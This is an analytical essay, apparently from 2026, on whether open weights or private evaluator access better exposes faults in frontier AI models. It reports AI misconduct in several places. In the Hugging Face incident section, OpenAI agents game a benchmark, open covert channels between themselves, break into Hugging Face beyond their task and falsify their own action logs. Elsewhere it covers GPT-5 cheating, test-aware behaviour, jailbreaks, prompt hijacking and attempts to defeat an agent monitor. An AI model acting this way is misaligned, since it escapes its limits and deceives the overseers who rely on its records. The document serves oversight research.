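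Models weaker than the best open ones in the relevant area belong to the lowest level, and DeepSeek can publish them after standard checks. If a model equals or beats the best open ones but not the best closed ones, it needs a further risk assessment and approval from an internal ethics committee. The top level covers models that match or beat the leading closed systems in at least one dangerous area. DeepSeek must show a sufficient margin of safety before it publishes the weights of such a model. If it can't, it may delay the release, substitute another version or limit some abilities, and it will decide separately whether to offer the model through its website and API.

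The policy turns added risk into a working rule, but all its levels depend on what other developers have done. If closed models continue to improve, a model that DeepSeek withholds because it falls in the top level could drop to the middle level within months without becoming any safer.

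## The case for private access by reviewers

A developer can let chosen outsiders examine a model's weights without publishing them. Supporters of this arrangement argue that safety reviewers need to see the evidence, but the public needs only the reviewers' conclusions.

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) described a general alternative to giving AI systems away, in which people interact with a system at arm's length, usually through a cloud service. The developer restricts what they can do with the system and stops them from getting round the restrictions by modifying it or working out how it is built. Shevlane hoped this would keep dangerous abilities from spreading while letting people use the safe ones.

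This suits customers better than reviewers. A reviewer who wants to know what a model could do without its safeguards has to modify it, which is what Shevlane wanted to prevent. In 2023, Benjamin Bucknall and Robert Trager examined what access outside researchers need for different kinds of work. They proposed a research API that would let researchers do more with a model than customers can.

Anthropic now makes a similar argument about its own records. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company says it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as information about computing power and training. Anthropic therefore shows this material to evaluators, who publish their reasoning and conclusions.

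### What each level of access lets a reviewer find out

Auditors disagree about how much access they need. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and lists several advantages. Such access exposes little of the developer's technology, works for any type of model, and lets auditors try situations that have not yet come up in real use. Auditors can also repeat their questions easily, and according to the paper, the answers are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system would behave in practice.

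That guarantee looks too strong for recent models, which can sometimes tell when they are being tested and may behave better as a result. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argued that auditors also need white-box access. It also called for "outside-the-box" access to the training methods, data, documentation and internal test results, which help auditors see how the developer made the system and decide what to test.

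The table divides these kinds of access more finely. Each row adds something to the rows above it.

| What the reviewer gets | A question it can answer | A question it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Will the product help an ordinary user plan a cyberattack? | When it refuses, is that the model or a separate filter? |
| Interface without safety filters | What will the model do for someone who gets past the filters? | Does it still have abilities that it has learned not to show? |
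| Fine-tuning | Does a little more training bring a suppressed ability back? | Did the model behave well because it recognised a test? |
| Reasoning records | Did it write that it was in a test, or plan to cheat? | Does the written reasoning match what produced the answer? |
| Weights and activations (the network's internal signals) | Does it behave worse if the reviewer suppresses the signals linked to recognising a test? | What in its training caused the behaviour? |
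| Training code and data | Did training reward the model for cheating? | Do the company's monitors cover every place where staff use the model? |
| Internal documents and staff | Who saw a warning sign, and what did they do about it? | What did nobody notice, write down or dare to mention? |

In practice, reviewers often skip levels of access. METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates leading models, has received evidence from Anthropic that would not come with a download of the weights. For its review of a 2025 Anthropic report on the risk that the company's models might sabotage its work, METR received the unredacted report and a draft internal critique of it, sent Anthropic written questions, and interviewed key employees. For its review of Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risks of automating AI research, METR could read five passages missing from the public version and got answers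 to more than two dozen questions.

The lower rows matter more now that some of the worst failures happen before release. Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only a model's final version, shortly before launch. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in, because that behaviour arose much earlier in development. Apollo, a group that studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, adds that a model could cause serious harm inside the company, for example by corrupting the training of its successor. Whether staff would notice depends on the company's procedures as well as the model.

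The best argument for private access is that even a developer that published all its weights would normally do so at the end of training, too late to prevent an accident during training.

### The embedded evaluators of autumn 2026

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei pledged to place independent evaluators inside Anthropic with access similar to employees'. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. An embedded evaluator works on the developer's premises or equipment, follows a model while it is being trained, and can talk to the people who make it.

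Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving METR this access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic fears leaks about architecture because the evaluators may also work for other companies, but that it will generally try to share such details when a question is important enough.

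METR's arrangement is the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in the first tier investigate narrow questions and need approval to publish. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, but the evaluators may criticise them in public. Evaluators in the third tier have similar publication rights and employee-like access.

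OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering four organisations, announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms of these agreements vary a good deal.

| Developer and reviewer | What the reviewer examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | The company's models, incidents and safety practices | No model architecture; Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto findings |
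| Anthropic and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report | First-tier access; Anthropic must approve publication |
| OpenAI and METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which it rewarded a model for success at tasks | A narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| OpenAI and Apollo | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Restricted contact with staff; OpenAI can ask for redactions |
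| OpenAI and Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | No published results on models that only OpenAI's staff use |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | The internal computations of models during training | The findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Altman's promise of "employee-like access" is hard to reconcile with these terms. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the access is not comparable to an employee's. Apollo's evaluators can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they have to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told the station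 that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can also ask to speak with more employees. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the programme and thought OpenAI had chosen credible partners, but concluded that the programme did not meet Altman's commitment. That seems fair, because the assessors can see some source code, training data and unreleased models, far more than an API customer gets, but most have a fixed list of things to examine.

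### Which arrangements are binding

Anthropic and OpenAI chose to admit these evaluators, and no law requires them to continue. Their chief executives made public pledges in September. The agreements that followed do create obligations, but many of the known terms restrict the evaluators, who must keep secrets and accept some redactions.

The White House accord of 29 September is also voluntary. Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed it. The signatories agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) notes that nobody had settled how these outsiders would be funded, how much they could see, or whom they would report to. A company could therefore keep its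 word by commissioning a fairly shallow review. OpenAI says its November programme supports its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

Legislation can go further, because a company can't withdraw from a legal duty when a review becomes awkward. Illinois's Senate Bill 315 provides for independent audits of leading developers, but only from 2028. California's Assembly Bill 1405, introduced in 2025, proposes a registry where AI auditors would enrol with the state and people could report misconduct by them. This would make it easier to hold auditors to account, but it wouldn't force a developer to hire an auditor or show them anything.

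As of December 2026, reviewers had delivered more under older, narrower arrangements than under the new ones. METR's list of publications up to early November includes reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report. It also includes the results of a three-week exercise in which one employee each from METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, tried to defeat OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. The list contains no general assessment by the team embedded at Anthropic.

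The OpenAI assessments have barely started. Transluce's pilot runs for six weeks from early December, so it will end in January at the earliest. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow it with a fuller assessment in early 2027, but they haven't agreed on the details. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces four months of work by a team of six, which will continue into 2027.

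### Reviewers who depend on the developer

A company that grants private access keeps much of the power over reviewers that it would lose by publishing the weights. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) observes that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses non-public information. The 2026 arrangements include examples of all three.

OpenAI had to approve each Transluce employee who would take part. It says it screens for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, as any company would want to do before showing outsiders its most valuable software. But OpenAI could also use this power to keep out a known critic. Transluce can request more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

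Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say over so much of it. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, so its judgement calls for some caution, but Transluce and Apollo themselves describe similar restrictions.

Time can limit a review as much as access does. The outside team that investigated the Hugging Face break-in initially had two days at OpenAI's offices, and later visits brought the total to six days. More documents would not have helped much without more time or people. The team already had so much to read that it delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, although it considered their judgement and reliability significantly worse than those of human researchers.

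Restrictions on publication weaken the argument for private access the most, because the public depends entirely on what reviewers can report. Transluce will examine at least one model that only OpenAI's staff use, but it can publish results only about released models. If it found that only the internal model deceived people, its public report could not include the finding. The full report would go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which could act on it, but the public would have to trust the committee to do so.

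Apollo faces a different restriction on what it learns from staff, which it can publish only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from having rumours and misunderstandings published as findings, but it also lets the company withhold information that only its employees know. Apollo may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm a statement and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

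### Money, business ties and a shortage of experts

Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR comes close to this standard. It takes no payment for its evaluations, though companies give it free access and tokens (units of model use), according to METR's *Featured Research*. It also raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Transluce is also unpaid for its work for OpenAI, though OpenAI covers the computing costs.

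Accenture, the consulting company, is a harder case. Anthropic named it as its first embedded evaluator and will pay it directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture and Anthropic have run a joint business group since December 2025. Accenture is large enough that it may not depend on Anthropic's money, but it still has a partnership to protect. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that a developer's embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with that developer, which would presumably rule out Accenture.

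Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's work at OpenAI looked much like a contract to help the company debug its models. This may make the models safer, but a team that helps fix a system is poorly placed to judge it afterwards, and the main readers of its findings will be the staff it works with.

Companies also have few reviewers to choose from. METR and Apollo are small organisations, and METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. A reviewer with access to several companies can compare their practices, but each company will worry that the reviewer might reveal its secrets to a rival. METR's embedded team therefore works separately even from METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

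Reviewers can also become targets for thieves. METR disclosed two security incidents in August 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other, attackers searched its public systems for weaknesses. METR believed the attackers had reached no sensitive information. The more a reviewer can see, the closer its security needs to be to the developer's, which is expensive for a nonprofit.

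Even skilled evaluators with full access would face unsolved scientific problems. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to ensure test results are informative about behaviour outside the test settings. Anka Reuel, a doctoral candidate at Stanford who studies evaluation, thought results became less accurate as researchers moved from testing single models to testing groups of interacting agents. People who test published models face these problems too.

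### Proposed remedies

The simplest proposal is to protect people who test AI systems without the developer's invitation. In 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues called for a "safe harbor", a commitment by companies not to sue good-faith safety researchers or close their accounts.

OpenAI has already offered something narrower to security researchers. In the 2023 version of its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy*, OpenAI promised not to take legal action over accidental, good-faith violations and waived terms of use that would hinder security research. In return, researchers had to keep their findings confidential until OpenAI authorised publication, which it aimed to do within 90 days. Anyone who came across source code or model weights had to stop testing and report it.

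A safe harbour makes black-box testing less risky but doesn't give anyone deeper access. Employees who speak to reviewers need protection too. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three employees, saying they had violated its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were fired because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whoever is right about the dismissals, reviewers will learn less from interviews if employees think a candid answer could get them fired.

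Another remedy is to let someone other than the developer choose the reviewer. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the parallel is imperfect. Bank examiners work for the regulator, so the bank can't replace them with people it likes better. A government could assign AI auditors similarly and pay them from a fee on all developers. It would still need to find enough qualified people, and if most of them worked for a few nonprofits, it would face the same difficulty as the companies.

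Evaluators have concentrated on the right to publish. The day before Anthropic announced its arrangement, METR proposed that developers let evaluators interview staff privately, publish in a timely way, and disclose redactions and limits on access. Anthropic accepted much of this. METR can tell readers that it considers a redaction unjustified, without revealing what was removed. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI declined and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It will also describe the conditions it works under, following AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum.

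*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a common scale of "AI Assurance Levels", which would show what a reader has to assume in order to trust an audit. For example, if the developer selected the records behind a report, the reader has to assume that the selection wasn't misleading. A higher level requires fewer assumptions but costs more. These labels would make it harder for a company to present a six-week pilot as a full audit.

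Published weights give everyone the freedom to repeat someone else's test, and none of these proposals fully replaces that. With private access, a second team has to negotiate with the developer first, and few teams could do the work.

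## Whether outsiders find more faults when code or weights are public

Linus's law, the idea that enough readers will find every bug, holds only if people read what a project publishes. Ordinary software provides the longest record for testing the idea. There is less evidence from AI, but outsiders have found faults in models that anyone could download, in models whose developers withheld the weights, and in a scientific system whose code came out six months late.

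### Old faults in public software

Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, a free software library that many websites used to encrypt their traffic. A computer could send a server a short message, claim that it was much longer, and ask for it back. OpenSSL didn't check the claimed length, so the server returned the message along with up to 64 kilobytes of whatever lay next to it in memory, which could include passwords and encryption keys.

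OpenSSL released the faulty code in March 2012, after one of its own developers had reviewed it. Anyone could read it, but nobody reported the flaw until April 2014, when Neel Mehta of Google and engineers at the Finnish company Codenomicon found it independently within days of each other. Mehta was working through the source code, while the Codenomicon engineers were improving a tool that tests programs by sending them faulty messages, which doesn't require the source code. Many companies relied on OpenSSL, but hardly any paid for someone to read the code, and the project had one full-time developer at the time and received about $2,000 a year in donations.

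In February 2024, a contributor using the name Jia Tan deliberately put a hidden backdoor in a new release of xz, a compression tool included in most versions of Linux. Jia Tan had spent more than two years earning the trust of the tool's maintainer. The backdoor would have let whoever held a secret key run commands on many of the machines that installed the release. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, exposed it five weeks later, before it had reached most users.

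Freund found the backdoor while investigating why remote logins to a test machine took about half a second longer than they should, not while reviewing xz. Public code helped him explain what he had found, but it had not led anyone to look. Jia Tan had disguised most of the backdoor as test data and left the script that activated it out of the public code repository, where a reviewer would normally start. The project's openness to work from strangers had also allowed Jia Tan to add the backdoor.

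In 2011, the German researcher Guido Schryen compared published flaws in 17 widely used open and closed programs. He found no significant difference in how serious the flaws were, how reports of them developed over time, or how vendors went about fixing them.

That comparison may be out of date, because reading code has become much cheaper. In January 2026 OpenSSL published fixes for 12 flaws, and the security company AISLE reported that its AI system had found all of them. Three dated from between 1998 and 2000, so reviewers had missed them even during the extra scrutiny that followed Heartbleed. In April, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. By Anthropic's account, about a thousand runs over OpenBSD's code cost less than $20,000 in total and found several dozen other problems. Both companies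 sell AI, but the maintainers of OpenSSL and OpenBSD confirmed these flaws by fixing them.

People still have to check the flaws that AI models report. The maintainers of curl, a tool for transferring data, stopped paying for bug reports in January 2026 because so many of the AI-written ones were worthless. Anthropic said in April that maintainers had fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws its model had found by then. It also said the model could find flaws in closed programs by reconstructing their source code from the compiled software, which would reduce the advantage of publishing source code.

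For AGI projects, inexpensive code review helps most with hand-built systems and published training code. An obscure project like those on GCRI's lists might now get a competent review for a few hundred dollars. Such review helps much less with a language model's weights, which contain no lines of code to check.

### AlphaFold 3 before and after its code came out

AlphaFold 3 is a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins together with the molecules that attach to them, such as drugs. The journal *Nature* published the paper on 8 May 2024 without the code, although it normally expects authors to provide code. Readers got a written outline of the algorithm and a website that allowed a small number of predictions a day, and only for a short list of molecules. Roland Dunbrack, who reviewed the paper for *Nature*, said he had asked for the code and never received it.

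Hundreds of scientists signed a letter of protest. Within days DeepMind promised to release the code in six months, and it did so on 11 November. Anyone could then download the code to run the model for non-commercial use, and academics could apply for the weights.

Meanwhile, several groups tried to rebuild the system from the paper. One of them, the start-up Ligo Biosciences, reported in September that the paper's outline seemed to contain several errors, including missing connections between layers of the network. Nobody outside DeepMind could tell whether the same errors were in its code or had been introduced when the paper was written. Anyone with the code could have checked this in an afternoon.

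Three researchers at the University of Basel later found a more important weakness in AlphaFold 3 and three similar systems. They took a protein that binds ATP, a molecule that cells use for energy, and altered its binding pocket so that it should no longer hold ATP. The systems often still placed ATP in the same spot, as if they had memorised its position without learning what holds it there. Anyone who can choose the inputs freely can run this test. The website allowed that for ATP, but not for most drugs, which were not on its list of available molecules. Withholding the code therefore delayed and narrowed the review but did not prevent it.

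### CAISI's tests of Chinese open-weight models

In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, reported on three DeepSeek models as part of a series of evaluations of Chinese models. Agents built on the most secure of the three were on average 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were working with. In a simulated office, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware. With a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to get past a model's refusals), the same model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

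The oldest of the three, R1, had been available for download for eight months by then. Later evaluations were quicker. CAISI published its findings on Kimi K2 Thinking on 12 December 2025, five weeks after Moonshot released the model on 6 November. A reviewer who tested only in English would have missed one finding, that the model agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when asked in Chinese but with only 7% in English.

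Outsiders can also check a developer's claims. According to DeepSeek's own results, its V4 Pro model was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI (2026) put the gap at about eight months, using tests it had chosen in advance, some of which the public had never seen. On PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another language, V4 Pro scored 44%, against 60% for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 78% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. CAISI ran V4 Pro on its own hardware, so DeepSeek never saw the private questions and could not train its next model on them.

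CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published a month after the model's release, covers hacking ability, resistance to hijacking and safeguards, for which Z.ai had given no results. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, but never refused in ten tasks that asked it to develop a working attack as a technical exercise. None of the publicly known hijacking attacks succeeded against it.

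CAISI had the weights for these tests but made little use of them beyond running the model. It didn't remove GLM-5.2's safeguards, although it notes that anyone hosting the model can, and the assessment includes no study of the model's internal signals. A reviewer with only a good interface to the model could have found nearly everything in these reports. Having the weights mainly let CAISI test without anyone's permission, keep its questions private, and first reproduce some of the developer's scores to confirm it had set the model up properly. The drawback is that CAISI's results describe the bare model, and Z.ai's paid service may behave differently, particularly on safeguards.

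Kimi K3 allows a rough comparison, because outsiders tested it before they could download it. Moonshot opened it to users on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that the model had completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, and that its safeguards never stopped it from trying. The two institutes found this without the weights, but the way the model was hosted limited them to a few tests. Their estimate of its overall hacking ability rests on a single benchmark, so it is less certain than those for other models. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) confirms that Moonshot later published the weights.

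### Faults in training data and training methods

Stable Diffusion, an image generator with public weights, learned from parts of LAION-5B, a public list of links to nearly six billion captioned images. In December 2023, 21 months after the list became public, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that he had confirmed more than 1,000 images of child sexual abuse among the linked images. LAION, the German nonprofit that made the list, took it down. Nobody could have compiled those findings from Stable Diffusion's weights. Outsiders also can't run the same search on a company's private image collection, so the same problem there would not appear in the public record.

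DeepSeek's case illustrates how little public weights reveal about training data. R1's weights have been public since January 2025, but they haven't settled whether DeepSeek trained on answers from OpenAI's models, as OpenAI suspects. DeepSeek has since written that some web pages it collected contained many such answers, but that it did not deliberately add any in the last stage of pre-training. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* finds that DeepSeek still hasn't made clear which data came from its own web crawling and which from existing public datasets.

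Outsiders found a fault in DeepSeek's training method because the company had published the formula, even though it kept its training code private. The method has a model write several answers to the same question and rewards those that beat the group's average. In March 2025, Zichen Liu and colleagues pointed out that the formula divides each answer's effect by its length. A long wrong answer therefore gets a smaller penalty per word than a short wrong one, so training can push a model to write longer answers when it is wrong. By then, the formula had been public for 13 months.

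### Emergent misalignment, studied from outside and inside

Emergent misalignment, discovered in 2025, is the best case for comparing types of access, because groups with different levels of access studied the same fault.

Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues, who worked outside the large AI companies, found the fault by accident while studying whether models can describe their own tendencies. One of the models they had fine-tuned described itself as badly aligned with human values. To follow this up, they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with a security hole without mentioning it. GPT-4o's weights are private, but paying customers could fine-tune the model through OpenAI's interface.

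The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code, as expected. But when the researchers asked it about unrelated matters, it sometimes said that AI should enslave humans or gave dangerous advice. It did this in about 20% of its answers to a set of selected questions, while the original GPT-4o never did. Models trained on the same code didn't give such answers when the user in the training data explained that the code was for a computer security class, so the insecure code alone couldn't explain the change.

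In February 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that the effect also appeared in an open-weight Qwen model, though it was weaker. Without that result, OpenAI could have ended outside research on the problem by changing what its interface allowed.

Other researchers could now examine the models' internal signals. In June 2025 Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues reported that they had produced the effect in open models with as few as half a billion weights, using bad medical advice instead of insecure code. Their fine-tuned models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. They calculated the average difference between a model's internal signals during good and bad answers. When they removed that pattern from the signals as the model ran, most of the bad behaviour disappeared. Removing the same pattern also reduced bad behaviour in models they had fine-tuned on different bad advice.

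OpenAI's staff published a similar explanation for GPT-4o within a week. They trained a second network to break the model's internal signals into separate features and found one that became much more active in misaligned versions. Strengthening that feature made a normal model misbehave. They also found that a few hundred good examples were enough to bring a misaligned model back to normal.

The outsiders and OpenAI each found an explanation in less than four months, so the outsiders were no faster with open weights than OpenAI was with private access. But the open weights did let people with no connection to OpenAI find an explanation and check each other's work. OpenAI could also look up which training text activated its feature most strongly, and much of that text was quotations from morally dubious characters. Researchers using Qwen could not repeat this step because Alibaba has not published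 the training data. Nobody outside OpenAI can check the analysis of GPT-4o.

In continued research on open models, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, recorded a model's internal signals in response to test questions before any harmful fine-tuning. They used these signals to partly predict how well aligned its answer to each question would be after that fine-tuning. If the result holds up, a developer might be able to see where a model is vulnerable before offering it for fine-tuning. Part of the work used signals from the model just after pre-training, a version companies seldom offer through an interface.

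### Tests of closed models before release

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested closed models since 2023, often before release and with more access than customers get. In a December 2025 report, AISI said it had found a universal jailbreak, one that works on a whole category of forbidden questions, for every system it had tested. Finding one for questions on biological weapons took its experts about 10 minutes with one model and more than seven hours with another released six months later. The report doesn't name the two models, so customers can't tell which one had the weaker safeguards.

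AISI's work also led to repairs. OpenAI said in September 2025 that the institute had sent it more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in the safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI had let the testers switch off some protections and read the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, which would show them why an attack had failed. OpenAI also said that CAISI had found a way for an attacker to take control of the computer ChatGPT Agent was using, and that OpenAI had fixed the problem within one business day. DeepSeek could not have made such a fix to copies of R1 that people had already downloaded.

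Access to a model's reasoning can also expose faults that don't show in its answers. METR tested GPT-5 before its release in August 2025 and had another AI review the model's written reasoning, which revealed many cases of cheating, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). When a model cheats well, its answer looks correct, so a reviewer who sees only the answer may count it as a success.

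### The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in

All the tests described so far were planned in advance. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research had the harder job of finding out why OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. The agents' records were private, and the public knew only what Hugging Face and OpenAI had disclosed about it. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. No outsider could therefore have tested it beforehand.

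METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what METR found in six days at OpenAI's offices. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an AI has to break into a program using one particular flaw and retrieve secret data as proof. The test's designers estimate that 30–40% of its target programs can't be broken into in the intended way. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. They were supposed to be isolated from each other, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages through a shared software store.

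Early on, the agents worked out how to generate the secret data for any task. They didn't use it because they expected the scoring system to check the record of their actions and disqualify them, but OpenAI had never turned on such a check. About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face, mostly to try to learn how the scoring worked. Many wrote in their reasoning that this was outside their task. The investigators found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

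Some agents also learned to falsify their own records, making it look as though they had run one command when they had run another. The investigators found this in 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts they read, or about 7%. All the cases they found were small tests of the technique.

The investigators nearly missed the successful falsifications because OpenAI at first gave them only part of the evidence. It provided about 80 transcripts that it had selected, and then about 200 more. To see how much was missing, the investigators randomly sampled 100 messages between agents and tried to identify who wrote each one. Of the 15 messages about Hugging Face, they could trace only three to an agent in their set. They warned in their draft that they might have missed important events. OpenAI's staff repeated the check on a larger sample, estimated that the set covered roughly 30% of the activity,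 and provided about 1,200 transcripts chosen by a simple keyword search. With these, the investigators could attribute 99 of 100 messages. They found the successful falsifications only after receiving these transcripts, because their earlier search for deception had missed them.

If they had stopped after the first visit, as originally planned, they would have reported in good faith on a minority of the evidence and not known about the falsified records. They needed a way to measure what was missing and a company willing to hand over the rest, which more time on the first set would not have given them.

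The investigators still faced serious limits. They could not run the main model, which OpenAI had locked away after the incident, so they could study its past actions but could not test how it would behave in other situations. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts, though it had taken part in the attack. They saw no sign that it lied to them, but they were not confident they would have noticed. METR also admits that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators affected some drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions.

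OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions about the events up to 13 July. They did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, or the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's systems. OpenAI has said publicly that the agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, but the investigators did not examine that period.

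### Which faults need which access

Outsiders have found serious faults using every kind of access. For each kind of fault, the table lists the least access that anyone used to find it in the cases above.

| Kind of fault | Least access that was enough | Case |
|---|---|---|
| The model helps with harmful requests | An interface | AISI's jailbreaks; Kimi K3 |
| Cheating that the answers conceal | The model's written reasoning | METR's test of GPT-5 |
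| Harmless-looking training makes the model dangerous | Fine-tuning through an interface | Emergent misalignment in GPT-4o |
| The internal cause of a bad tendency | Weights | Emergent misalignment in open models |
| Illegal or planted material in the training data | The data | LAION-5B |
| A training rule that rewards the wrong thing | Training code or an exact description | DeepSeek's formula |
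| Agents escape their limits and falsify records | Internal logs and interviews | Hugging Face |

Outsiders strictly needed published weights for only one row of the table, and even there OpenAI's staff found a similar explanation privately. An interface was enough in the other cases, but partly because the developer allowed fine-tuning or agreed to switch off its filters. With public weights, a reviewer needs no permission to fine-tune the model or run it without filters, and other people can repeat the work.

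Code matters less for trained models than Linus's law would suggest. The faults in the table most closely related to the code are in the data and the training rule, which most open-weight developers keep private. Published weights would not have helped anyone discover what happened at OpenAI in July 2026, because the evidence was in logs of a model that was never going to be released.

Counts of known faults can't establish whether open models have more faults or whether openness helps outsiders find more, because outsiders can find faults only where someone lets them look or can't stop them. CAISI has published so much about Chinese models partly because the White House's AI Action Plan directs it to, and because nobody in China can refuse it the weights. Its announcement of the DeepSeek results quoted the Commerce Secretary saying that "American AI dominates", so it also had a political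 reason to publish unflattering findings. Developers of closed models face less pressure of this kind. They often decide which results outsiders may publish, and some faults that reviewers find never become public.

Nobody knows how large the uncounted part is. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens of other incidents at the major AI companies, and few of them have had an outside investigation. Even in the Hugging Face case, the terms OpenAI agreed with METR and Redwood did not cover how the agents learned to behave this way, which is the most important question for preventing a repeat. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI's own inquiry found evidence that its training may have contributed.

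## Whether openness tightens the race

Bostrom's worry that openness would leave the leader no time for safety drew partly on a formal model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). The paper first came out as a technical report, and a journal version followed in 2016.

### The model

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each can get ahead by taking fewer precautions. The model uses five symbols:

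- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, meaning its skill at building AI. It can lie anywhere between 0 and *μ*, and every value is equally likely.
- *μ* is the highest possible capability. When it is large, skill mostly decides the race. When it is small, a team gains more by skimping on safety.
- *s* is the safety level a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
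- *e* is enmity, or how much a team minds losing to another, from 0 to 1.

Each team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability *s*, the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to every other team, while a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team doesn't care who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

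Armstrong and colleagues then looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

### Two teams that know each other's capability

Suppose both teams know that the leader's capability exceeds the follower's by *D*. Call the leader's safety level *s*₁ and the follower's *s*₂.

1. The follower wins only if its score is higher, which means *s*₂ must be below *s*₁ − *D*.
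2. If it wins in this way, its expected payoff is slightly less than *s*₁ − *D*.
3. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *s*₁(1 − *e*).
4. Overtaking therefore pays only if *s*₁ − *D* is greater than *s*₁(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s*₁ > *D*/*e*.
5. The leader wants to be as safe as it can while still winning, so it chooses *D*/*e*, or 1 if *D*/*e* is greater than 1.

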